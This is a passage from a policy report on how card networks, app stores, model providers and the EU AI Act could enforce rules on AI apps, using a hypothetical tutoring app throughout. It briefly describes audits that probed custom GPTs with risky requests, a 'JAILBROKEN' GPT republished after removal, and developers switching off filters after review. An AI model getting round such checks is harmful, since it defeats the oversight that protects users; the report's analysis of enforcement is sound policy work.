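Card networks learn little about illegal content from disputes, because someone who knowingly buys an illegal image is unlikely to dispute the charge. Mastercard investigates these sales separately. Cases can start with the police, copyright owners, industry groups, public complaints or Mastercard's own checks. The acquirer usually has five business days to hand over the merchant's contract, its monthly sales and a plan for fixing the problem.

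The main rule, 5.12.7 in Mastercard's rulebook, prohibits transactions that are illegal or that, in Mastercard's "sole discretion", may damage its reputation. Mastercard's examples include filmed or AI-generated images of nonconsensual sex and unauthorised synthetic images of real people. The card networks' rules therefore apply directly to some AI applications. If an app uses an open-weight model to make sexual images of real people, no model provider can cut off its access to the model, but it can still lose the ability to accept card payments.

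An acquirer that breaks the rule can owe $200,000 for each merchant involved. It can owe $2,500 a day instead if it proves that the violation began less than 80 days before Mastercard notified it, so a ten-day violation would cost $25,000. Mastercard may also reduce the fine for acquirers that look for violations themselves:

| What happened | Acquirer uses an approved monitoring service and meets its requirements | Acquirer doesn't |
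|---|---|---|
| The acquirer or its service found the violation, and it stopped before Mastercard identified it | No fine | No fine |
| Mastercard found it, and it stopped within two business days | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Mastercard found it, and it took longer to stop | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Model providers could offer developers a similar bargain. A provider could promise a tutoring company in writing that an incident won't count against it if the company finds the dangerous user, closes the account and reports what happened. Without such a promise, a developer might reasonably worry that it will only draw attention to itself by reporting a violation.

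### The shared list of terminated merchants

A merchant that loses one acquiring bank could go to another, so Mastercard runs a shared list called MATCH, recently renamed MATCH Pro. If an acquirer ends its relationship with a merchant and has reason to believe there was a problem that Mastercard specifies, such as excessive fraud, it must add the merchant to the list within five days. Every acquirer must search the list before signing a new merchant.

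The search compares the names, addresses, phone numbers and tax numbers of both the company and its owners, and it finds names that sound alike. An owner therefore usually can't avoid detection just by registering a new company. If one acquirer lists a merchant that another has already searched for, the system can alert the acquirer that searched for up to a year after its search.

Mastercard expressly allows acquirers to take on listed merchants, so a listing isn't formally a ban. But an acquirer that takes one on must pay if the merchant causes trouble again, so many presumably refuse. Visa's guide also requires acquirers to list merchants they terminate for cause.

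A MATCH listing lasts five years and is hard to remove early. Mastercard may remove it if the acquirer reports adding the merchant by mistake, or if a merchant listed for poor data security has fixed the problem. According to The Green Sheet, a payments trade publication, these are typically the only grounds for removal. A shop that had too many disputes in its first year and then solved the problem would normally stay on the list for the rest of the five years. People can also be listed because a thief opened a merchant account in their name.

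### The 2021 rules for adult sites

In December 2020, Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after a *New York Times* column about videos of rape and child abuse on the site. The following April, it announced new rules for websites that sell adult content, to take effect that October.

The 2025 version of the rules requires a site to check the identity and age of everyone who uploads material. Uploaders must keep written consent from every person shown and verify that all of them are adults. The site must review everything before publishing it, resolve complaints within seven business days, and remove a video if it can't establish that the people in it consented. It must also send its acquirer a monthly report of flagged content and complaints. If Mastercard asks, the acquirer must give it a login to inspect material behind a paywall.

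These are substantial protections for people who appear in such videos, and Mastercard could apply them in many countries without waiting for legislation. It is much less clear how much abuse they have prevented. Reviewing every upload is also expensive for small, lawful sites. In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate the policy, arguing that it harmed people who make a living from legal adult content.

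The OnlyFans case shows that complying with a network's rules may not be enough. In August 2021 the site announced it would ban sexually explicit content. Its chief executive blamed banks and said Mastercard's new rules had not affected the decision because OnlyFans already complied with them. The company dropped the plan within a week, saying it had obtained the assurances it needed.

### The games removed from Steam and itch.io

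In July 2025, payment companies' rules led two online game stores to remove or hide adult games. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had objected to *No Mercy*, a game about rape and incest, and published an open letter asking payment companies to stop serving stores that sold similar games. Within days Valve, which owns the game store Steam, removed many adult games and banned content that might violate the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. A week later itch.io, a smaller store popular with independent developers, hid all its adult content from search without warning. It said it had to act urgently to protect its ability to take payments.

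The companies and campaigners gave different accounts of who had demanded this:

- Collective Shout said it had gone to the payment companies because Steam ignored its complaints. It said its objection was to games involving rape, incest and child sexual abuse.
- Valve said its payment processors had cited Mastercard's rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand. They rejected Valve's reply that it tried to sell any game that was legal to distribute. Valve said Mastercard itself hadn't contacted it, although Valve had asked it to.
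- Mastercard said it hadn't evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases.
- Stripe, according to itch.io, said it couldn't support sexually explicit content because of restrictions from its banking partners.

All four accounts could be true. Mastercard doesn't need to evaluate any game if its acquirers know it can fine them $200,000 for a sale it considers damaging to its brand. A processor can honestly cite the rule without having received an order. Visa also requires every acquirer to define which kinds of business it permits, restricts and prohibits, so a bank can refuse a whole category that the network allows. Correspondence between the banks and processors isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the pressure came from Mastercard and how much from cautious intermediaries.

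Mastercard's assurance about lawful purchases depends on several sets of laws, because its rule covers the law that applies to the buyer, both banks, the merchant and Mastercard itself. A game that is legal where the store is based may be illegal where the buyer lives.

Banks have a financial incentive to exclude games that might lead to a fine. Suppose a bank earns $100 a year from sales of one game. A $200,000 fine would equal 2,000 years of that income, so the bank is better off without the game if it thinks the chance of a fine each year is above 1 in 2,000. If the game turns out to be lawful, the bank pays its developer nothing for the mistake. Itch.io hid works that nobody had complained about because checking them individually would have taken longer than hiding them all. At the end of July it began showing free adult works in search again, since they needed no card payments.

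One of PayPal's acquiring banks also stopped processing Steam payments in several currencies, which Valve linked to the dispute over content. Customers paying in those currencies couldn't use PayPal to buy any game on Steam, including games with no disputed content.

### Which parts would work for AI?

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that companies renting out computing power check their customers as banks do. It doesn't address how to enforce usage policies inside other companies' products, so the comparison with card networks below is this report's own.

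Cloud hosts and gateways are the closest equivalents to acquirers. AWS already reviews records and can suspend customers, and OpenAI requires approved intermediaries to investigate misuse, but cloud hosts and gateways lack a published schedule of fines. A model provider could fine a gateway for each serious violation it fails to stop promptly, which would give the gateway a reason to check its customers before signing them up.

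The gateway would then have the same incentives as Steam's banks. If it earns $100 a month from the tutoring company, it won't risk a $200,000 fine to keep it. It might also drop apps about sexual health, drug counselling or security research, because a classifier can flag their users' lawful questions. Setting fines in proportion to what the gateway earns from a customer would reduce this problem, and so would letting developers appeal to the model provider. Fines could also be hard to enforce against the largest hosts. A bank can hardly do without Visa, but AWS sells many companies' models, so it could bargain over the terms.

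Many developers buy directly from the model provider, so there is no intermediary like a merchant's bank to fine. The provider can question or suspend those developers itself, which is harder for Visa to do with a small shop.

AI has no complaint signal equivalent to a disputed card charge. A cardholder who loses money sees the merchant's name on a statement and can ask the bank to get the money back. A pupil who asked for a starvation diet and got one may be satisfied, and the victim of a romance scam doesn't know which model provider to complain to. Model providers rely mainly on classifiers instead.

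Complaints could still help when a product harms or alarms its own users. A model provider could require every consumer app to include a button for reporting answers directly to the provider. If parents had been able to report Kumma's answers about knives and matches this way, OpenAI might have heard about them before PIRG did. The provider could also compare complaint rates between similar apps, as Visa does with merchants.

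But a free complaint button is easier to abuse than a card dispute, which requires a purchase. Campaigners or competitors could send thousands of complaints about a lawful app. Complaint ratios also handle rare, very serious violations poorly, because one set of working instructions for a nerve agent matters more than 1,600 rude replies.

Model providers have no public equivalent of MATCH, the card industry's shared blacklist. If they built one, they could copy its searches by owner, its standard reasons for listing and its expiry date for listings. They could also let each company decide for itself how to treat a listed developer. OpenAI's identity checks already collect some of the information such a list would need.

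Model providers shouldn't copy MATCH's limits on removal, which could turn a mistake like Belo's suspension into five years on the list. A safer list would also remove developers who had fixed the problem. Competing companies that share such a list might need antitrust advice, especially if they agree to refuse the same customers.

The reasons for listing a developer would matter as much as the appeals. Stealing credentials or running a scam bot is a good reason to warn other model providers, but building a lawful political chatbot, which one provider prohibits and another may allow, is not. A list that included both kinds of developer would let the strictest company's rules spread to all the others.

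## How app stores enforce rules on apps

Apple and Google can try every app before they list it, while Visa may never see what a shop sells. Apple and Google also have a contract with each developer, so unlike Visa, they don't need to act through a bank.

Suppose the tutoring company wants to offer its tutor as an iPhone app. It sends Apple the app, a description, the answers that determine its age rating and a login for the reviewer. If Apple finds a problem, it rejects the app and cites the guideline, and the company can fix the app or appeal. Apple also reviews each new version and can remove an app later. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* make the developer responsible for everything in the app, including other companies' software, and state that Apple will expel anyone who tries to trick the reviewers. They leave Apple plenty of discretion, since it rejects anything "over the line" and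 quotes a judge's remark, "I'll know it when I see it", to explain where that line is.

### What a reviewer can test

A reviewer can easily check whether an app has a report button or a suitable age rating. A model's answers are harder to check because they vary. If a tutoring app gave a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000, a reviewer who tried 20 prompts would have only a 2 percent chance of seeing one.

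The app can also change after approval. Most of an AI app runs on the developer's server, where the tutoring company could rewrite the system prompt, switch models or turn off a filter without sending Apple a new version. Apple forbids hidden features, but someone would have to test the app again to notice one that the developer switched on after the review. OpenAI's former app review had a similar weakness, though Apple's reviewers at least try the product.

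Both stores also rely on users to report problems. Apple requires apps with user-generated content to filter objectionable material and let people report it and block abusive users. Google has a separate policy for AI-generated content, which covers chatbots where conversation is a central feature and apps that make images or video from prompts. Developers of these apps must prevent prohibited content, such as material that facilitates child abuse, and let users report offensive output without leaving the app.

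Those reports go to the developer, which works for the tutoring app because a parent could report the starvation diet and the company would probably want to fix it. It works badly for an app that makes fake nudes from people's photographs, because the user wanted the picture and the woman in it may not know which app made it.

Apple also now requires developers to clearly disclose how they share personal data with third parties, as Sifaoui (2025) describes in *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software*. Apple applied this rule to AI in a rejection notice that a developer quotes in *iOS App Review*, a post on Apple's developer forum. Apple requires the app to explain what data it sends to an outside AI service, name the service and ask the user's permission first. The tutoring company would have to tell pupils that their messages go to OpenAI or Anthropic, which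 Anthropic's own rules don't require.

### Apps that undress people in photographs

Google bans apps that claim to undress people, even as a joke. Apple bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and anything "just plain creepy". In 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, twice found dozens of apps in both stores that could make a clothed woman in a photograph appear naked or barely dressed.

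The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*, published in January, tested the top results for search terms such as "nudify", along with apps from a list supplied by CNBC. The researchers uploaded AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist and asked each app to undress them or put their faces on naked bodies. The group's *Dangerous by Design*, published in April, tested the first ten results for each of seven search terms.

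| | Apple App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| January: undressing apps found | 47 | 55 |
| Apps removed soon afterwards | 28 by Apple's count, 27 by the researchers' | 31 |
| April: apps in the search results | 46 | 49 |
| Those that could undress a woman | 18 (39 percent) | 20 (41 percent) |
| Apps removed soon afterwards | 15 | 7 |

Since 38 of the January apps were in both stores, the researchers had found 64 different apps. People had downloaded them more than 705 million times and spent $117 million on them. The stores take up to 30 percent of this spending, so they may have earned as much as $35 million. But these totals cover every use of the apps, and many of the apps are general video makers or face-swapping apps that people also use for jokes. The researchers used only free features and counted some apps because of the templates on display, without testing them.

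The April percentages describe the apps someone would find when looking for an undressing app, not the stores as a whole. They also depend on counting pictures of women in bikinis, which the researchers think break Google's rule against degrading people. Some developers disagree, and one said Google had investigated its app and found that it complied.

According to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*, researchers from Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand for a working paper. They found that 109 could make nude images of people without their consent, and another 16 refused only some of the attempts.

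The stores also helped people find these apps. Apple showed an ad for one at the top of the results for "deepfake", and when the researchers typed "AI NS", Apple's search suggested a longer query that led to several more. Thirty-one of the apps in the April study were rated as suitable for minors. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* notes that Apple had approved some of the January apps for children as young as four. These ratings matter because students use such apps on one another. Senator Ossoff's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) quotes a middle school student who said people couldn't feel safe coming to school after fake nudes of classmates circulated.

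Many developers could have prevented this fairly easily. An app called AI Dress Up detected that it had made an adult image and blurred it, but let the user tap to see it. Its developer released a fix for Android on the day he replied to the researchers. Another app, WonderSnap, would not show a woman topless on an iPhone but did on Android. When the researchers retested three of the January apps for the April report, all three had stopped producing nudes, though they still produced bikini pictures.

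Apple and Google could have run the same tests, which needed only a phone, a fake photograph and a sentence or two. They missed apps that undressed a woman on the first request, which is much easier to catch than a one-in-1,000 failure. Some developers may have added the feature after review, but the stores could still have found these apps by searching for "nudify". Google said it investigates violations "when [they] are reported to us", which leaves much of the searching to journalists and campaigners.

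### What Apple and Google did about Grok

In January 2026, users of the social network X were asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to edit photos of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Some of the pictures showed children. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing real people's pictures in this way.

Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and the separate Grok app from their stores. In *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, Senator Wyden's office argued that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claims that their stores are safer than downloading apps directly. Both apps were still in both stores at the end of the month.

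Apple had acted privately, according to a letter it sent to the senators. NBC News obtained the letter, and MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) reported on it in April. In the letter, as quoted in MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026), Apple said it had reviewed new versions of both apps and decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not. It rejected the Grok update and warned that it could remove the app. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* adds that Apple later approved a new version. Google also kept both apps listed, but it isn't clear whether it privately pressured xAI.

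Apple's threat probably helped. When the Tech Transparency Project tested Grok for its April report, the app refused to undress women on both iPhone and Android. But regulators in several countries were investigating by then, so Apple's threat may not have been the only cause. Rejecting an update is also a weak way to stop ongoing harm, because the previous version stays in the store and on people's phones. Apple also kept its decision private, so other developers couldn't learn from it what Apple would tolerate.

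In May, the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition of 55 organisations asking state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google over these apps. The EU has since banned the apps.

### When the store also runs the model

Apple can't see the conversations on the tutoring company's server, but OpenAI didn't have this problem with custom GPTs because it ran the model, held the instructions and processed every conversation. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions, files and sometimes connections to outside services. Builders could publish them in OpenAI's GPT Store after automated and human review.

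Outside researchers found many apparent violations, even though they could see only the store listings and the answers the apps gave them. The three main audits are *GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) and *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026).

| Audit | GPTs examined | Method | Share in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
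| Shen and colleagues | 755,297, found with 10,000 common English words | An AI model scored each listing, then two people checked the high scores | 0.3 percent (2,051) |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 782, found with words such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework" | Five direct requests to each GPT, with an AI model judging the answers | 58.7 percent (459) |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | 1,500 medical GPTs, including the 1,000 most used | An AI model scored each listing for risk | 49.8 percent |

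The results differ so much mainly because the audits measured different things. Shen and colleagues searched the whole store but counted only GPTs whose listings openly showed a prohibited purpose. They left out health advice because OpenAI's rules on it had become unclear. Ogundoyin and colleagues looked only at medical GPTs and included health advice among the possible violations. Rodriguez and colleagues chose risky subjects and failed a GPT for even one bad answer out of five. Their failure rates ranged from 7.4 percent for cybersecurity GPTs to 98 percent for romantic ones.

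Rodriguez and colleagues also applied a stricter test than OpenAI's wording suggests. OpenAI banned GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", but the audit failed any GPT that engaged in romantic role-play. None of the three figures is a good estimate of how many GPTs in the whole store broke OpenAI's rules.

Many of the failures came from OpenAI's own model. Rodriguez and colleagues gave the same requests to ordinary GPT-4, which also failed for 348 (91 percent) of the 382 failing GPTs whose requests they could repeat. Someone who built a GPT for summarising documents could fail the audit just because GPT-4 writes essays when asked. Removing that GPT would achieve little, since a pupil could get the same essay from ChatGPT.

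OpenAI sometimes acted quickly on reports from researchers. Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 GPTs on September 11, 2024, and 1,316 of them were gone two weeks later, by far the largest removal the researchers had seen. When Rodriguez and colleagues reported GPTs, OpenAI replied after five days and asked them to fill in a public form for each one. Only seven of the GPTs they had reported disappeared in the next two weeks. Shen and colleagues' list may have been easier to act on because people had checked every entry and it included GPTs for malware and fraud.

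OpenAI could have afforded to find these GPTs itself. Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 on testing all 782, or about 1.3 cents each. At that price, testing all 755,297 GPTs in the larger audit would cost less than $10,000. If half of them then needed five minutes of human review, at the researchers' estimate of $1.25 each, that would add about $470,000. Rather than lacking the money, OpenAI more likely gave the work a low priority or didn't think many of these GPTs were doing much harm.

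OpenAI also missed some easy cases. Five builders put their GPTs back in the store after OpenAI removed them. One builder published "Vortex GPT" days after OpenAI removed "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]". OpenAI had the instructions for both versions and could have compared them.

OpenAI could see less when a GPT sent data to an outside service. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) reports that OpenAI required a link to a privacy policy but didn't review the policy's contents, and that one link led to a placeholder address. Ogundoyin and colleagues found 170 medical GPTs that connected to outside services, and 57 percent of them had no accessible policy. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) found that only 5.8 percent of connections to outside services clearly disclosed the data they collected, and that some collected passwords, which OpenAI prohibits.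 A simple program could have found the dead links, though OpenAI couldn't easily check what an outside company did with a password.

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs and replacing them with plugins, which combine instructions and files with connected apps. People can no longer create custom GPTs from personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives December 11, 2026 as the standard retirement date for affected business customers.

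Apps in ChatGPT and many of the tools in Anthropic's software directory depend on a server that the developer controls. The model provider sees the traffic between its model and that server, so it knows more about what the app or tool does than Apple would. But the developer can still change the server after review.

### Telling apps how old their users are

A store can also help developers enforce rules by giving them information, such as a user's age. Apple or Google may know that a pupil is fifteen even if the tutoring company doesn't, because a parent entered the child's age when setting up the phone.

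Texas and Utah passed laws in 2025 that require app stores to verify users' ages, get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, and pass the user's age band to the developer. Under California's less strict Digital Age Assurance Act, signed that October, the person setting up a device enters the user's age or birth date without an ID check. Apps can then request the user's age band, which is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. A developer that receives the band is legally considered to know the user's age range.

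On December 23, 2025, nine days before the Texas law was to take effect, a federal judge blocked it, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. The judge compared it to requiring bookshops to check every customer's age at the door. Texas appealed. The stores' main duties were to start in May 2026 under Utah's law and on January 1, 2027 under California's Act.

The tutoring company could pass the pupil's age band on to the model provider in the system prompt, which would show that the pupil is a minor without revealing a name or birthday. The company would also find it harder to claim it didn't know it was serving a child.

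The age band will sometimes be wrong. A fifteen-year-old may borrow a parent's tablet, or a parent may enter a false age to avoid restrictions. The tutor may receive no band at all for pupils who use it through a website. The California approach still seems worthwhile for an app like this, since a band that is usually right is much better than guessing a pupil's age from questions about algebra. The Texas and Utah approach may be more accurate, but it makes adults prove their age even to download a calculator app.

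### Losing the store or losing the model

An AI app usually needs a store to reach people's phones and a model to produce its answers, so the store and the model provider can each enforce rules on it. In one case from the April report, neither did so until outsiders tested the app.

Researchers searched Apple's app store for "undress" and found an app called Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat. The app displayed a message that xAI might process their images, then produced an image of a topless woman. The developer confirmed that he was using xAI's Grok but said he'd had "no idea" it could produce such extreme content. He tightened the app's moderation, gave the app a blander name and raised its age rating from 16 to 18. The Grok app refused similar requests in the same tests, so xAI had evidently protected its own product better than this customer's.

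Apple and xAI each had information that should have made them suspicious. Apple could see "Uncensored" and "No Filter" in the app's name, and xAI received the request to undress the woman. Apple could have told xAI about the app, since it named xAI as its supplier. If stores routinely told model providers why they had removed an app, the providers could check whether the same developer was running others.

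If xAI cuts off a developer, the app stops working for everyone, including existing users, until the developer connects another model. If Apple removes the app from its store, new users can't get it there, but installed copies usually keep working. The developer can also move to a website, which Apple doesn't control. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) lists search engines, advertising platforms and deepfake communities alongside app stores as places where people discover these tools, so an undressing app that loses its listing can still find customers.

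## What the EU AI Act assigns to each party

An undressing app that moves from Apple's store to a website no longer has to follow Apple's rules, but it still has to follow the law. The European Union's main law on AI is the AI Act, which has come into effect in stages since February 2025. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed several of the Act's duties and banned undressing apps. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows each change.

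A developer that dislikes one company's usage policy can switch to another company's model, but the Act still applies. It also applies to companies outside Europe that offer their products there, so an American tutoring company with pupils in France has to comply.

### Roles under the Act

The Act treats models and products separately. A *general-purpose AI model*, such as GPT or Claude, can competently perform many different tasks and can form part of many different products. An *AI system* is in practice the product itself, such as ChatGPT or the tutoring app. The Act then assigns duties according to what a company does with the model or the system:

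- A *provider* develops a general-purpose model or an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. OpenAI is the provider of GPT. The tutoring company is the provider of its tutor, although it has never trained a model.
- A *downstream provider* builds a model into an AI system, as the tutoring company does.
- A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority. A school that gives the tutor to its pupils is a deployer.

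Someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional purpose isn't a deployer under the Act, so the fifteen-year-old who asks the tutor for a starvation diet has no duties under it. Anthropic's usage policy, by its terms, does apply to end users.

If the tutoring company sells directly to families, it may be both a provider and a deployer, because it runs the tutor on its own servers. Cloud hosts are harder to classify because the Act defines a *distributor* as a company that makes someone else's AI system available, and a host that sells access to a model alone isn't clearly supplying a system.

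### What model providers must tell their customers

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official copy of the provision, sets out four main duties for every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The company must:

1. keep technical documentation about the model and give it to regulators on request;
2. give information about the model to companies that intend to build on it;
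3. have a policy for complying with copyright law;
4. publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The information for developers must give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. *Annex XII*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents, including the usage policy. The documentation for regulators must also include the policy.

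These duties give the tutoring company a claim to information that its contract may not provide. If OpenAI knew that a model's safeguards weakened in long conversations, the company could argue that OpenAI had to disclose this as a limitation. OpenAI can still protect trade secrets, so the company couldn't demand every test result or the details of a classifier.

A model provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights, is exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The exemption is fairly narrow, and a company loses it if, for example, it charges for commercial use of the model, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. But a developer that builds on an exempt model may have to find out the model's limits for itself.

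*Systemic risk* comes from the most capable models and can affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its provider must then test the model, including with deliberate attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office; and protect the model against theft and hacking.

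All these duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but companies have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect.

Model providers can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that doesn't follow the Code has the same legal duties as one that does, but must show the Commission in some other way that it meets them. The Commission also has to consider commitments made under the Code when it sets a fine.

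### No general duty to enforce a usage policy

None of these provisions requires a model provider to enforce its usage policy against customers. A provider could satisfy Article 53 by sending the tutoring company a copy of the policy, without ever checking whether anyone follows it.

The duty to reduce systemic risk comes closer, because it expressly includes risks from the *use* of a model. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, its provider might have to monitor requests and cut off dangerous users to reduce that risk adequately, and so enforce one part of its policy. It wouldn't have to enforce its rules on exam grading or academic dishonesty, which have little to do with systemic risk. The duty also doesn't apply to models below the systemic-risk class, which may include the cheap one that the tutoring company uses.

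A general duty to enforce usage policies would give companies a reason to delete rules, since they write the policies themselves and regulators could fine them for every rule they didn't enforce. Companies with long lists of prohibited uses, such as Anthropic, would also have far more to enforce than companies with short ones. It makes more sense for a law to specify the harms that companies must prevent, whatever their policies contain.

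### The tutoring app as a plain tutor

Suppose first that the app explains algebra and answers homework questions, but doesn't grade anyone. Under Article 50 of the Act, the tutoring company must design the tutor so that it clearly tells pupils, no later than their first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The company can skip this if the fact is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. An app called "AI Tutor" might qualify for this exception, but a notice is easy to add, and an eleven-year-old may miss what is obvious to an adult.

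The company must also mark the tutor's output in a way that software can detect. Both duties have applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), though products already on the market had until December 2 to add the marks. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* gives chatbots as an example of a product whose provider must tell people about the AI.

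Disclosure is easy for the tutoring company, but marking text may be harder. One method slightly changes how the model chooses its words, which only the company running the model can do. The tutoring company receives finished text, so it may need OpenAI's help to meet a duty that the Act assigns to the tutoring company.

None of this would prevent the starvation diet. The Act prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, but only if the system is meant to distort their behaviour substantially or has that effect, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. One terrible answer from a maths tutor probably doesn't amount to exploitation. The prohibition would more likely cover a companion app that played on children's loneliness to keep them talking.

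If the pupil followed the diet and became seriously ill, the Act might not require any company to inform a regulator. The illness would fit the Act's definition of a serious incident, but the duties to report such incidents cover high-risk systems and models with systemic risk, and a plain tutor is probably neither. OpenAI might have to report the case if the model behind the tutor posed systemic risk, but it would first have to hear about it, and the Act doesn't require the tutoring company to tell OpenAI.

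### When the tutor grades students

The company's position changes if it sells schools a version that marks end-of-year essays. The Act lists some uses as *high-risk* in an annex, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces. In education, these uses include deciding who gets into a school, evaluating learning outcomes, and watching for cheating during tests. A product that marks essays for a school evaluates learning outcomes, so it is very likely high-risk.

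The category may also include products that award no formal grades, because evaluating learning outcomes counts even when a school uses the results only to steer pupils' learning. If the tutor quizzes a school's pupils and chooses their next lessons from the results, it could be high-risk. A practice quiz that a pupil takes at home is less likely to count, because the wording refers to learning in educational institutions.

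The Act makes exceptions for systems that don't significantly threaten people's health, safety or rights. A tool that only copies a teacher's marks into a spreadsheet might qualify because its task is narrow and procedural. One that checks finished marks for inconsistencies without replacing the teacher's judgement might also qualify. The exceptions don't apply to systems that profile people. A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified person to review certain exam grades, but this review probably wouldn't qualify a system for an exception, because the AI's mark would still influence the teacher's.

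The table compares the parties' main duties in the two versions of the app. The extra duties in the last column start on December 2, 2027. The Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2, 2026.

| Party | Plain tutor | Added if the tutor grades for schools |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Give developers information about the model, including the usage policy | Agree in writing what information and technical help the tutoring company will get |
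| Tutoring company | Disclose the AI and mark its output | Manage risks, keep technical documents and logs, assess and register the product before selling it, and correct problems |
| School | Help staff understand AI | Follow the instructions, supervise the system, keep logs and tell students about it |
| Pupil | None | None, but may gain a right to an explanation |

The tutoring company takes on the most work. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces a list of duties that includes assessing whether the product meets the Act's requirements, signing a declaration that it does, and adding the CE mark, which also appears on products such as toys. For most high-risk uses, including education, the provider can do this assessment itself, so no outside body checks the grading tool before schools start using it. The company would also have to report serious incidents, such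 as a fifteen-year-old coming to serious harm because of the grading tool.

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the school's duties. The school must use the tool according to the company's instructions and have people with the right training and authority oversee it. If following the instructions might endanger someone's health, safety or rights, the school must stop using the tool and inform the company and the authorities. It must also tell students that it uses the tool to help make decisions about them. A state school must also register its use of the tool in the EU database.

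A student harmed by a significant decision based on the tool's output can ask the school to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The student might ask whether the teacher changed any of the AI's marks. The school can answer only if it has kept track of these changes, and the tutoring company could help by recording both the AI's marks and the teacher's.

The school and the company must also keep any of the system's automatically generated logs that they control for at least six months. Parents who complained after the model provider had deleted its own records could still rely on these logs, though they might not contain every word the pupil typed.

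### The written agreement with the model provider

The grading company can't meet all these duties alone. For example, it needs to know how reliably the model marks essays and whether a new version marks them differently. The European Commission's *Article 25* therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply.

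Standard API contracts mostly set out what developers owe model providers, while this requirement would make them also set out what providers owe developers. It is uncertain how much this would help a small company. OpenAI has far more bargaining power than the tutoring company and could offer every customer the same brief terms. But the Omnibus added fines for breaching this article, so OpenAI would risk a fine if its terms left out something customers clearly needed. The AI Office may publish model contract terms, which would give small companies a starting point, but their use would be voluntary.

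Suppliers of free and open-source tools don't need a written agreement, but that exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. A company that downloads an open-weight model such as Llama to grade essays therefore seems to need an agreement with Meta, although Meta may not know that the company exists. Meta could perhaps deal with this by adding the necessary information to its standard licence.

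### Older products and AI toys

A grading tool that reaches the market before December 2, 2027 has to meet the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. But if schools run by public authorities are meant to use it, it must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change.

This gives the tutoring company a reason to launch before the deadline and then change as little as possible. But it is difficult to leave an AI product unchanged for years, because model providers retire old models, and replacing the model that does the grading could well count as a significant change.

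Toys come under a different part of the Act. An AI system in a toy such as the Kumma teddy bear is high-risk only if the law requires an outside body to assess the product and the system is either a safety component or the regulated product itself. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude, for example, features that only assist users or provide convenience. A component also counts if its failure endangers someone's health or safety, so a regulator might argue that a bear with bad safeguards qualifies. FoloToy could reply that the chatbot is for entertainment. If such toys qualify, the duties start on August 2, 2028.

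### When a customer becomes the provider

A school could also take on the tutoring company's duties by accident. If it buys the plain tutor and uses it to grade final exams, it has changed the product's purpose in a way that makes the tutor high-risk, so the Act treats the school as the provider of the grading system. The school would then have to carry out the assessment, write the technical documentation and register the system itself, which few schools could do.

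A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system by substantially modifying a system that is already high-risk or by putting its own name on one. If it only adds its name, it and the original provider can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.

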